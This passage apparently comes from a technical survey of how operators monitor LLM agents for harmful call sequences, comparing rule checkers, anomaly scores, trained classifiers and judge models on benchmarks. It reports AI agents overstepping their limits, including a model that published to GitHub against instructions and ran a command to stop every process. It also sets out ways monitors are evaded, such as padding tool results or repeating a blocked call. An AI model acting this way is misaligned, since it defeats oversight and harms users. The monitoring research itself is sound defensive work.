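The paper's abstract reports the result in the last row. The rules for that row were derived from data that included every trace in the test, so the result says little about how the system would handle new tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal chose this set-up to match rival defences whose written policies cover the whole benchmark. The middle rows, where the tasks changed, are more informative for an operator. There, the system still blocked most attacks but also stopped between a fifth and a third of normal sessions.

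Much of that loss comes from how users phrase requests. In the new tasks, the user typically states at least one sensitive value, such as the account to pay. In the original tasks, the user may just tell the agent to read a file and pay the bill, so every value comes from a source that an outsider could have written. Such requests look like attacks to a classifier trained on the new tasks.

The language model alone, with a carefully tuned prompt, blocked 95.4% of attacks on the new tasks and only 2.0% of normal sessions. The main advantage of the learned layers on this benchmark was therefore speed. The full XGBoost version added 0.07 seconds per session, while the language model alone added 2.4 seconds. The researchers argue that the layers also reduce dependence on a judge that an attacker might manipulate.

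The provenance records have two limitations. First, the agent reports them itself, and hostile text may already be influencing it. The software can check copied values against the claimed source, but it cannot check summaries. Second, Agent-Sentry classifies sources by who could have written them, not by who may read them. In the office example, a confidential file that only the user can edit would probably count as trusted and the web page would not, so the leak would appear to have a more trustworthy source than the normal email. To catch accidental leaks, an operator would also need confidentiality labels, like the lists of permitted destinations in *ChainCaps*.

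### Turning a pattern into a rule

Once an analyst has found a dangerous pattern, a written rule can catch every later occurrence without further learning. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for such rules, based on linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of its examples, G(search → F cite), requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some later point. Here G means "at every point from here on", → means "implies" and F means "at some point from here on".

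For the office agent, the rule in words is that once the agent has read private data, it must not send email for the rest of the session. In temporal logic:

G(read_private → G ¬send_email)

Both normal workflows satisfy the rule because neither contains both calls. The leak violates it at the third call, and so does the version with a translation in between. AgentLTL evaluates its built-in tests over a whole trace, so the safest way to write the rule there is ¬InOrder(read_private, send_email), which forbids read_private anywhere before send_email. A similar test, Before, compares only the first use of each tool, so it would miss an agent that sends a harmless email, reads the private file and then sends another email.

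A program can enforce this rule before the damage happens. When the agent proposes the email, AgentLTL adds the call to the trace so far and determines that no later action could repair the violation. AgentLTL can check the citation rule only after the session ends, because the agent might still cite its source at the end.

A rule's effectiveness also depends on what happens after a violation. In the setting that worked best for most of the models tested, AgentLTL blocks the call and warns the agent, but if the agent immediately repeats the identical call, AgentLTL allows it as a deliberate override. This is reasonable for keeping an agent to a procedure, but it would be a serious gap in preventing leaks, because an agent under an attacker's influence could repeat the call.

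The rule is also too broad, because it would stop the harmless session in which the agent saves a private summary and later emails a public one. An analyst could narrow it by allowing the email once the user approves it, or by adding a test of where the email's text came from. AgentLTL allows user-defined tests of this kind, but Elkoussy and Perez did not evaluate any privacy rules.

Their rules come from experts or reference solutions, not from logs. If an analyst derives a rule from mined traces, someone still has to decide whether to forbid a pattern that is missing from them. The agent may never have emailed a private summary only because nobody has needed it to.

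Analysts can check that a suspected pattern is widespread before acting on it. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several language-model agents. Some read a sample of traces and propose patterns, and others test each proposal against the whole collection. In one set of exam questions, an agent had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers. The system found that in 94 of these, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. A count of tool names would not reveal this pattern, because it depends on what the code means. Manglik and colleagues tested the system on task performance and not on security, where the harmful sessions may be too few to appear in a sample.

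Rules about the order of calls can also flag many successful runs. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models tasks with a prescribed procedure and simple arithmetic tools, and every model broke the order requirement more often than any other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, yet gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs.

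## Scoring unusual sessions by statistical methods

Statistical detectors score each session by how unusual it is, so an operator can read the most unusual sessions first. A workflow model that only accepts or rejects a trace gives the operator no way to rank the alarms. Statistical scoring comes from intrusion detection on Unix computers in the 1990s.

### Short sequences of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a detector that looks for signs of break-ins in the system calls of running programs. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. The detector learns only from normal runs and does not use the calls' arguments or timing.

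The detector slides a window along each normal trace and records, for every call, which calls followed it at each distance from 1 to k. In a new trace, it counts the pairs of calls that it never recorded at that distance. In the paper's example, k is 3 and the normal trace is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. If a new trace has "open" as its fourth call instead of "mmap", 4 of its pairs are new. A trace of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, here 18, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

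This old method would catch the leak by the office agent described earlier, because read_private had never come two or three steps before send_email. With k = 3 and the same two normal workflows, each sometimes including a translation, the three test sessions would score as follows:

| New session | New pairs | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| read_private, summarise, send_email | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| read_private, summarise, translate, send_email | 1 of 6 | 17% |
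| read_private, summarise, save, read_web, summarise, send_email | 6 of 12 | 50% |

Recording pairs at a distance also needs much less data than recording longer patterns. With 24 activities and k = 5, there are 2,880 possible entries, compared with about 191 million possible sequences of six. But the harmless session, in which the agent does one normal task after the other, scores higher than either leak.

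The 1996 experiments had the same difficulty. They used a record of about 1,500 entries for sendmail, a Unix mail program, built from 112 test messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A forwarding loop, an error in which two accounts keep forwarding mail to each other, scored 1.8%. That was higher than one run of an attack that gave the intruder control of the machine (1.5%). Forrest and colleagues reported these rates without choosing a threshold, so the study has no false positive rate.

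Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs have fixed code, so their calls come in locally consistent orders, and because an exploited program usually departs from those orders. These reasons apply less well to an agent, because a language model chooses each call and a harmful combination may contain only familiar steps. The researchers expected to miss attacks in which the program makes a normal set of calls, and they left open how to choose the normal runs. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal runs from both live use and constructed tests for *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

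### The surprise of each next call

The 1996 paper suggested, as a possible next step, using the expected frequency of each sequence instead of only its presence or absence. A model that predicts the next call can supply these frequencies. The surprise of a call is

s_t = −log₂ p(a_t | earlier calls)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the call that actually followed. The unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (2016) describes a neural network that learns to predict the next system call from normal traces. It flags a sequence if the average surprise is above a threshold.

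Suppose an agent often emails its summaries, so that send_email follows summarise with a probability of 0.3. That step has a surprisal of about 1.7 bits, even when the summary is confidential and the recipient is a stranger. A harmless step with a probability of 0.001, such as looking up a public holiday, has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Any threshold low enough to catch the leak would also flag the holiday lookup and most of the agent's normal emails.

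The score also depends on how many previous calls the model conditions on. For the office agent, a model that conditions only on the previous call gives read_private a probability of 1/2 at the start, summarise a probability of 1, and send_email a probability of 1/2. The leak therefore scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 bits, the same as each normal workflow. If the model conditions on the two previous calls, its raw estimate for send_email is zero, because send_email never followed read_private and summarise in the training data, and the surprise is infinite. Analysts usually avoid infinite scores by adding a small count to every possibility. Adding one for each of five activities gives send_email a probability of 1/105, or 6.7 bits of surprise, so the leak now scores well above the normal workflows.

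A detector also has to combine the steps of a session into one score. A sum penalises long sessions, and an average can hide a single odd step: one call of 10 bits among 49 calls of 1 bit gives an average of only 1.18. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses a running total instead:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise of step t relative to healthy sessions, and κ is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. If κ is 0.5 and every step has a z of 1, the total rises by 0.5 a step and passes 4 at the ninth step. The monitor, trained only on healthy sessions, predicts a list of numbers that describes the next step, including its text and type of action. Surprise is the error in that prediction.

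A running total takes time to grow. In sessions with at least nine steps left after a failure began, this monitor caught 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler one with no memory. With three steps or fewer left, the advantage was 9 points. A leak often happens on the last call, as it did when the agent pushed the API key to GitHub, so no later calls can add to the total. Test sessions can also be too short. Those in the AgentDojo benchmark have only three to five calls, too few for modelling behaviour, so *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) joined tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Its per-session detector starts scoring at the twentieth event, while the API key leaked in four calls.

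Dubey also tested the monitor on ATBench, the collection of safe and unsafe traces, after removing sessions with fewer than four steps. The AUROC was 0.779, and the monitor caught 31.1% of the unsafe sessions. It did best when the agent exceeded its privileges (50.8% caught) and worst when the agent gave inaccurate information (3.8%). These results are modest, but they are among the few for a detector that needs no examples of harm, which makes them relevant to harmful combinations that nobody has foreseen.

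Such a monitor needs recalibration when the agent's model changes. After calibration on Qwen2.5 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama 3.1 8B and raised false alarms in 75% of healthy sessions. Recalibration on sessions from the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. The automata mined by Cho and colleagues transferred between models much better, probably because the order of calls depends more on the task than on the model, which affects the wording of each step.

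*LogCDM* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo, 2026), which scores sessions in ordinary computer logs, combines next-event surprise with two measures of how far a session's transitions depart from normal ones. One of those two measures can be broken down by transition, so an analyst can see which steps raised the alarm. Scoring a session takes 5.5 to 10.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### Turning a session into features

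Many detectors convert a session into features, which are numbers that a classifier can use, and learn to separate harmful sessions from harmless ones. The leaked-key session has four kinds of information that could serve:

| Information | In the leaked-key session | Can it separate the leak from its harmless counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | read_file, write_file, shell, shell | No, the tools are the same |
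| Timing | Gaps of 3 seconds, about 7 minutes and 6 seconds | Probably not |
| Text | Arguments and results, including the key | Possibly |
| Links | The file's content reappears in write_file | No, harmless settings reappear too |

Dubey's monitor can use the delay of each step, but the released configuration leaves it out because delays depend on the machine. Timing may be more useful for catching loops and stalled tools than for catching leaks, which need not be unusually fast or slow.

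A sentence encoder, which is a neural network, usually converts text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. An API key is a short random string, so its presence in a longer file may barely change the embedding that a general-purpose encoder produces. Searching for strings that look like secrets would be a more direct way to detect the key.

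### Which features and models work

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared these kinds of information, apart from timing, on two public collections and a mixture:

| Collection | Harmless sessions | Attacked sessions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 34 |
| ATBench | 502 | 497 | 2,084 |
| Combined, with 832 more harmless sessions from a third source | 1,939 | 4,294 | 2,118 |

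RAS-Eval, the main collection, has 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and web search. The detector runs after a session ends. It turns the session into a graph with each call as a node and links consecutive calls. It also links a call to a later one if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier call's result, or any of that result's first five words that has more than four characters. To avoid accidental matches, it skips this check for results longer than 1,000 characters.

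In the leaked key example, this rule, like the string matching described earlier, would probably link the read to the write but not the write to the push. It would also miss a long confidential report that the agent read and then emailed.

Zavrak tried two main sets of features for each call. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the result. The content features were two embeddings, one of the arguments and one of the result, each based on the first 512 characters. Three of the models were graph neural networks, which mix the features of each call with those of the calls linked to it. The other models did not use the links and took pooled features as input, meaning the average and maximum of each number across all calls in the session.

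To test the models on unfamiliar work, Zavrak put 70% of the tasks in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in the test set, with no task in more than one. The results on RAS-Eval, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | Features | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | Metadata | 0.640 | – | – |
| GAT (graph network) | Content | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
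| Plain neural network | Pooled content | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GCN (graph network) | Content | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | Content | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | Pooled content | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | Pooled content | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | Pooled content | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

Content made much more difference than the graph. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, matched the best graph network without using any links, and the tree-based models beat both. The metadata figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across the three runs, but that variation is too small to explain the gap. An operator whose privacy rules forbid storing arguments and results would lose most of this detector's ability to detect harmful sessions.

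### Tasks shared between training and test

Zavrak also split the RAS-Eval sessions at random, as many studies do. With the same type of model and training procedure, the AUROC with metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898. With content features, it rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

The collection has 4,402 sessions for 80 tasks, or about 55 per task. A random split puts roughly 11 sessions from an average task in the test set and 38 or 39 in the training set. The model can then learn which tools and arguments appeared in the attacked versions of each task and recognise them in the test set. Zavrak calls this task memorisation. In practice, users bring tasks the model has never seen, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well it would detect attacks.

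This problem is worse in some collections than in others. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, to test a classifier that only counts tool names. Its AUROC was 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. All tasks in one area of AgentDrift share the same tools, so the names reveal little about the particular task.

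### Why 0.975 is weak evidence for combinations

The attacks in RAS-Eval replace a tool's arguments, falsify its results or do both. In one of Zavrak's examples of the second kind, a compromised server changes the answer to a safety check from "true" to "false". About 82% of the attacks alter both sides. With GraphSAGE, in one of the three runs, recall depended heavily on what had changed:

| What the attack alters | Sessions in the test | Recall |
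|---|---|---|
| Arguments and results | 527 | 86.9% |
| Results only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

In a harmful combination of safe tools, the results are genuine and every argument can be what the user would expect. None of the three attack types is a sequence of unaltered calls, so the test does not measure how well the detector finds one. The detector's lower performance on attacks that alter only the arguments suggests that such a sequence would be harder to detect than most of the attacks in the test.

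Pooling also loses the order of the calls, because the average and the maximum do not depend on it. XGBoost would therefore give the same score to both orders of the calls in the patent example, if the tools return the same messages. The graph networks retain some order, but their links have no direction, so they would give the same score to an agent that reads a private file and then sends an unrelated email as to one that sends the email first. Pooled features still record that a private file and an outgoing email occurred in the same session, like the co-occurrence counts described earlier.

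Eight language models produced the harmless sessions in RAS-Eval, while GLM-4-Flash produced all of the attacked ones. A classifier that uses the text could therefore partly learn to recognize GLM-4-Flash's writing style rather than the attack. Zavrak checked that the metadata could not identify the model, but acknowledges that the text still might.

Results were weaker on ATBench, where the best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest with a recall of 61.3% and a false positive rate of 21.1%. ATBench sessions are short, typically two or three calls, and their attacks are subtler. The data was split by label rather than by task because ATBench has no shared tasks.

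All of these classifiers also learn from labelled attacks, and an operator will have none for a combination nobody has seen. Zavrak tested whether a graph network would need fewer labels if it first learned features from harmless sessions, and found that it did not. With 10% of the RAS-Eval labels, this two-stage method reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for ordinary training on the same labels. With all the labels, the two methods were about equal.

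### Detectors on a second benchmark

Keeping the steps in order helps on some data. Abbasi and colleagues compared two detectors on AgentDrift that both use ten general features, such as session length. The detector that also used the sequence of tool names had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.879 for the one that instead added a count of each tool. Part of the gain may come from the sequence detector's more flexible model.

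*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses a small neural network that reads the embeddings of all steps in order, along with features that indicate whether an action involves someone outside the user's known contacts. Its F1 score was 0.983 on AgentDrift tasks absent from training. In 98.7% of attacked sessions, it also identified exactly where the hostile text had entered. Pinjari and Saint-Germain caution that a single generator produced all the data, and that a simple lookup of names and other background details can classify 86% of the sessions.

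That caution was justified. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, including their own version of DriftNet's design, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo sessions. All five were at chance:

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| General features | 0.830 | 0.482 |
| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 |
| General features and tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 |
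| Step embeddings in order (DriftNet's design) | 0.998 | 0.481 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 |

The word-frequency detector scored 0.996 on AgentDojo when the researchers trained it on that benchmark. The task was easy because at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and in none of the harmless ones. Accidental combinations contain no attack phrase, so this cue would not help detect them. A language-model judge with no training on either benchmark scored 0.930 at ranking the AgentDojo sessions.

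Some of the remaining signal was also easy to manipulate. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tend to have shorter tool results. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the result that carried the hostile text, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector with tool counts and from 68.2% to zero for the sequence detector. They did not test whether the longer text would still have fooled an agent.

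Hiding the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new, lowered the sequence detector's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.674 and raised its false positive rate at a fixed threshold from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding some names during training kept the false positive rate at about 5% to 7%. An operator who often adds tool servers would need this precaution and would still have to check the threshold on local sessions.

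### A language model trained on synthetic traces

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) covers sequences of actions that look harmless one by one but form an attack together, which is closer to the problem of harmful combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 35,026 synthetic traces from templates. In one pattern, one agent queried a database, a second compressed the data and a third uploaded it to an outside server. In others, an agent gained privileges step by step. The traces included timestamps, agent names, tools and arguments.

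Del Rosario added 45,825 examples from 18 public datasets, bringing the total to 80,851, and used them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model that already specialised in security. The main round of training covered about 12,000 examples, or 15% of the total. Two short rounds followed, one with 111 new examples about agent security and one with 30 adversarial examples.

Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 74.3%, but on a quiz of 70 multiple-choice questions about security. The test on actual traces was much smaller, with 15 malicious and 15 harmless ones, and the model had to choose among three labels:

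| Model's label | Malicious traces | Harmless traces |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 5 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 |

Zavrak cites this study for a false positive rate of 66.7%. That figure is in the paper, and it means the model labelled 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious. With so few traces, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 85%. The figure also makes the model look better than it is, because the model labelled the other five harmless traces suspicious and labelled no trace benign. If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, the false positive rate is 100%. Ranking the traces by the three labels gives an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly below chance.

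Zavrak's comparison table also lists the model as XGBoost or a random forest, but it was a fine-tuned language model. The result therefore doesn't show how tree-based classifiers would perform on such traces.

In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model classified this as data exfiltration. Del Rosario attributes the errors to training data that was an estimated 90% attack-focused. Harmless traces were scarce, but the 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of training data, in which general examples of helpful and factual answers make up almost a quarter of the total. A revised prompt stated that most business workflows are benign and included a correctly labelled example of the same kind of reporting task, but the overall results did not change. Del Rosario proposes retraining on 80,000 harmless and 80,000 malicious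 traces, with a target false positive rate of 30% to 50%. A model that met this target would still flag about a third or more of an operator's normal sessions.

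## Reading the whole sequence with a language model

A second language model, called a judge or a guard model, can read a session and assess the combined effect of its calls. It receives the user's request and the calls so far as text. It needs no earlier sessions from the same agent, because its training covered what common tools do. In the leaked-key session, a judge could detect the API key in the output of read_file and, because "git push" uploads committed files, predict before the last call that the key is about to become public.

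A judge that examines the next call together with its history can block the call, but must decide without knowing how the session will end. Reading the finished trace gives the judge more evidence, but the harm may already be done. Some developers instruct the acting agent to check itself instead of using a second model. Li and colleagues, who wrote the patent example, tested agents on 483 cases and found that they usually completed harmful chains of innocuous-looking calls and that defensive prompts helped only partly. One likely reason is that an agent checking itself works from the same input, including whatever misled it.

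### Judging the next call

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a guard model called TS-Guard to check each call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the request, the history, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis and then makes three judgements:

1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the proposed call linked to an attack by an outsider, such as a prompt injection?
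3. Is the call safe, controversial or unsafe?

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled calls. Each answer earned a reward of 1, minus a third for every wrong judgement, so the model lost reward if it rated a call correctly but misjudged the request behind it. They then tested it on 7,188 calls from other benchmarks and subject areas. The table counts controversial calls as unsafe. Its false positive rates follow from the published accuracy, recall and sample sizes, and GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, serves as a comparison:

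| Test set | Source of danger | TS-Guard: recall | TS-Guard: false positives | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Malicious user requests | 97% | 46% | 96% | 78% |
| Agent Security Bench | Injected instructions, often to use openly malicious tools | 94% | 4% | 60% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | Injected instructions to misuse ordinary tools | 89% | 7% | 100% | 62% |

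AgentDojo is the closest of the three to harmful combinations, because its tools are harmless in themselves. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call there but also flagged most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues attribute such errors to injected text in the history, which can bias a judge toward flagging every later call. TS-Guard was much better at distinguishing safe calls from unsafe ones, though its results depend on the threshold. If an operator blocked only the calls that TS-Guard rates unsafe and allowed those it rates controversial, false positives on AgentDojo would fall to about 1% and recall to 53%.

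All the danger in these tests comes from a malicious user or an outside attacker, so they don't measure how well TS-Guard handles accidents like the leaked-key session. In that session, the correct answer to TS-Guard's first two questions is no, so detection would depend entirely on the third.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge built into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, mainly to catch accidents. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and is instructed to consider their combined effect. For example, if the agent writes a script and later runs it, the judge has to evaluate what the script does. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A second stage then reasons at length about whatever the first one flagged.

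On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go further than its user wanted. The two stages together missed 17% of these, and the first stage alone missed 6.6%. The sample is small, but few other tests in this field use harmful actions that arose during real work.

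### Judging a finished trace

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that reads a trace, classifies it as normal or anomalous, and gives the number of the first faulty step. An operator could then return the agent to the point before the fault instead of restarting the task. The researchers also propose running the judge at intervals while the agent works.

To get traces with known faults, they took 34,436 good ones from areas such as mathematics, programming and web navigation. They introduced an error at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the session. This gave them the location of each fault without labelling it by hand, and human reviewers of a 500-trace sample agreed with the location in 94.5% of cases. The final collection has 63,484 traces, half of them normal. The anomalies are of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers:

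- **Task failure:** the agent reasons badly or makes a wrong call, and the task fails.
- **Inefficiency:** the agent finishes the task but wastes steps on loops or detours.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already complete.

TrajAD, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 81.8%, which is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous traces. The same model without fine-tuning scored 70.4%. The difference was much larger for locating faults. TrajAD identified the right step and described the error acceptably in 53.8% of cases, while none of the four models without fine-tuning reached 10%. The researchers required a description because they found that models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

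Many of these anomalies are ordinary mistakes or wasted effort rather than security harms. By TrajAD's criteria, the leaked-key session would probably count as normal, since the agent completed the task, wasted no steps and stopped when it was done. A language model wrote the later part of every anomalous trace, so if its style differs from that of the original traces, TrajAD could partly be detecting that style. When the researchers left one area, simulated physical tasks, out of the training data, TrajAD still detected anomalies there almost as well (83.1%, compared with 83.8%), but its success at locating them fell from 53% to 38%.

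*AgentDoG* (2026) is a framework for diagnosing security risks in finished traces. Its test set is a 500-trace version of ATBench, in which every unsafe trace has labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the consequence. *ATBench* (2026) provides no labels for individual steps, so it cannot test whether a judge finds the right step. A single step number would also be a poor answer for a harmful combination. For example, the first necessary call in the leaked-key session is read_file, which the user's request required, and an analyst would need all four calls to understand the leak.

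### OpenAI's monitor for long sessions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company began to monitor whole sequences. A limited group inside OpenAI had been using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, it published results on GitHub although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

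After pausing access to the model, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

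OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that all the ones they missed were low-severity. It doesn't give the number of replays, the share of actions caught, the cost or the false alarm rate, although it has continued tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

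The replays are weak evidence about the monitor itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, and the account has no separate result for the monitor. The severity ratings may also reflect luck. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage because it timed out. By the time of the report, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

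### Unfamiliar cases, context and reasons

The best argument for a language-model judge is that it might recognise a harmful combination that nobody has described, but the evidence for this is indirect. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on three areas of Agent Security Bench, and it caught 94% of the unsafe calls in seven others, including finance and medicine. Abbasi and colleagues found that an untrained judge did far better on AgentDojo than detectors trained on a different benchmark. But both studies tested for prompt injection, a familiar kind of attack, in new subject matter, so neither measures how often a judge finds a new harmful combination of individually safe tools.

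The evidence that context helps is stronger. Anthropic tried a version of its judge that received the tool calls without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. For example, a call that deletes a branch of a code repository looks the same whether the deletion is a mistake or what the user asked for.

Facts about the surrounding system also improve the verdicts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger judge caught about half of those the earlier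 version had missed. The judge now also checks whether the destination of a git push is public, private or trusted before the push runs. In the leaked-key session, this check would distinguish a serious leak from a push to a private repository.

Anthropic also compared the judge with people. It recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one of the approval prompts in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 13.6% of cases, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed level. These are Anthropic's own figures. They give good reason to doubt that approval prompts would catch a harmful combination, but they don't measure whether the judge would, because each command in the study was dangerous by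 itself.

A judge can also give a reason, which a session score does not. Mou and colleagues tested whether reasons are useful by sending TS-Guard's output back to an agent, which could then revise its plan. Without a guard, injected instructions succeeded in 86.5% of tests on one part of Agent Security Bench. The rate fell to 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating, and to 7.0% when it received the full analysis. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks with the full analysis (58.1%, compared with 52.5%). Reasons might also help analysts investigate alarms, but the researchers tested only agents.

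### Cost and long traces

A judge that checks each call before it runs must process the history again every time. Over a session of n calls, it processes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 call records. For 50 calls that is 1,275 records, while a judge that reads the finished trace once processes 50. Software can reuse much of the computation for the earlier calls, but every check still delays the agent. TS-Guard took 1.36 seconds per check on average, which would add 68 seconds to a session of 50 calls. AGrail, a more elaborate checker that used GPT-4o, took 8.75 seconds per check, which would add more than seven minutes. Anthropic saves time by skipping the judge for actions such as file reads and edits inside the project, and by running the slower second stage only when the first flags an action.

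Some traces are too long for many judges. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing command-line agents, reports that traces often run to thousands of lines, and it uses a judge that can accept a million tokens (word fragments). Mou and colleagues capped TS-Guard's training prompts at 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words of English, so a long coding session would far exceed the length of anything TS-Guard was trained on.

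Even when a trace fits in the judge's context window, the judge may not connect the relevant parts. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence in long traces as sparse, delayed and compositional, meaning that few steps matter, their consequences come much later, and the danger appears only when the steps are put together. Some judges address this by keeping a running memory of safety-related facts. The score of one such judge, MAGE, fell from 78% to 55% on LongSafety, a benchmark for long interactions, as the context grew. A judge with a running memory has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. For example, when the agent in the leaked-key session read the configuration file, nothing had yet suggested that its contents would reach GitHub.

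Once a trace is complete, TRACE condenses it into 16 learned numerical summaries. A second model reads these alongside the original text, so it can still check details missing from the summaries. TRACE's score on LongSafety fell only from 79% to 76%. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning only slightly on R-Judge, a benchmark with short traces, but by 13 to 15 percentage points on two other benchmarks. Hong and colleagues designed TRACE for complete traces, so an operator who wanted to block calls would have to rerun the compression as the session grew.

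### Missing facts and misleading text

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the risky action but accepted weak evidence that the user had authorised it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

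Other facts are missing from the trace altogether. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that emails a presentation to an internal group, as instructed. The group includes an outside address, but only the membership list shows this. They compared a judge that reads the trace with one that never sees it and instead inspects the files, accounts and other data after the session:

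| Tests | Confirmed harms | Found by trace judge | Found by environment judge | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system and browser | 66 | 35 (53%) | 60 (91%) | 62 (94%) |
| Computer use (OS-Harm) | 61 | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) |

In the first set of tests, the environment judge made nearly all the detections. In the second, the trace judge caught several cases in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but changed nothing in the environment. The environment judge raised false alarms on 14 of the 86 harmless sessions in that set, compared with 6 for the trace judge. Running the environment judge cost about $0.51 per session with one model and $0.04 with a cheaper one. Setia and colleagues recommend it for improving test suites, not for live monitoring. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. That judge made about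 half as many checks of the environment as the environment judge and missed more harm.

A guard model can also encode information from the trace without reliably using it in its verdict. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) found that open-source guard models did no better than chance on pairs of traces that differed only in the schema of the called tool. Yet a simple classifier could detect both types of harm they studied, harmful content and unsafe tool use, from the guard models' internal states. An operator can use such a classifier only with access to the model's internal states.

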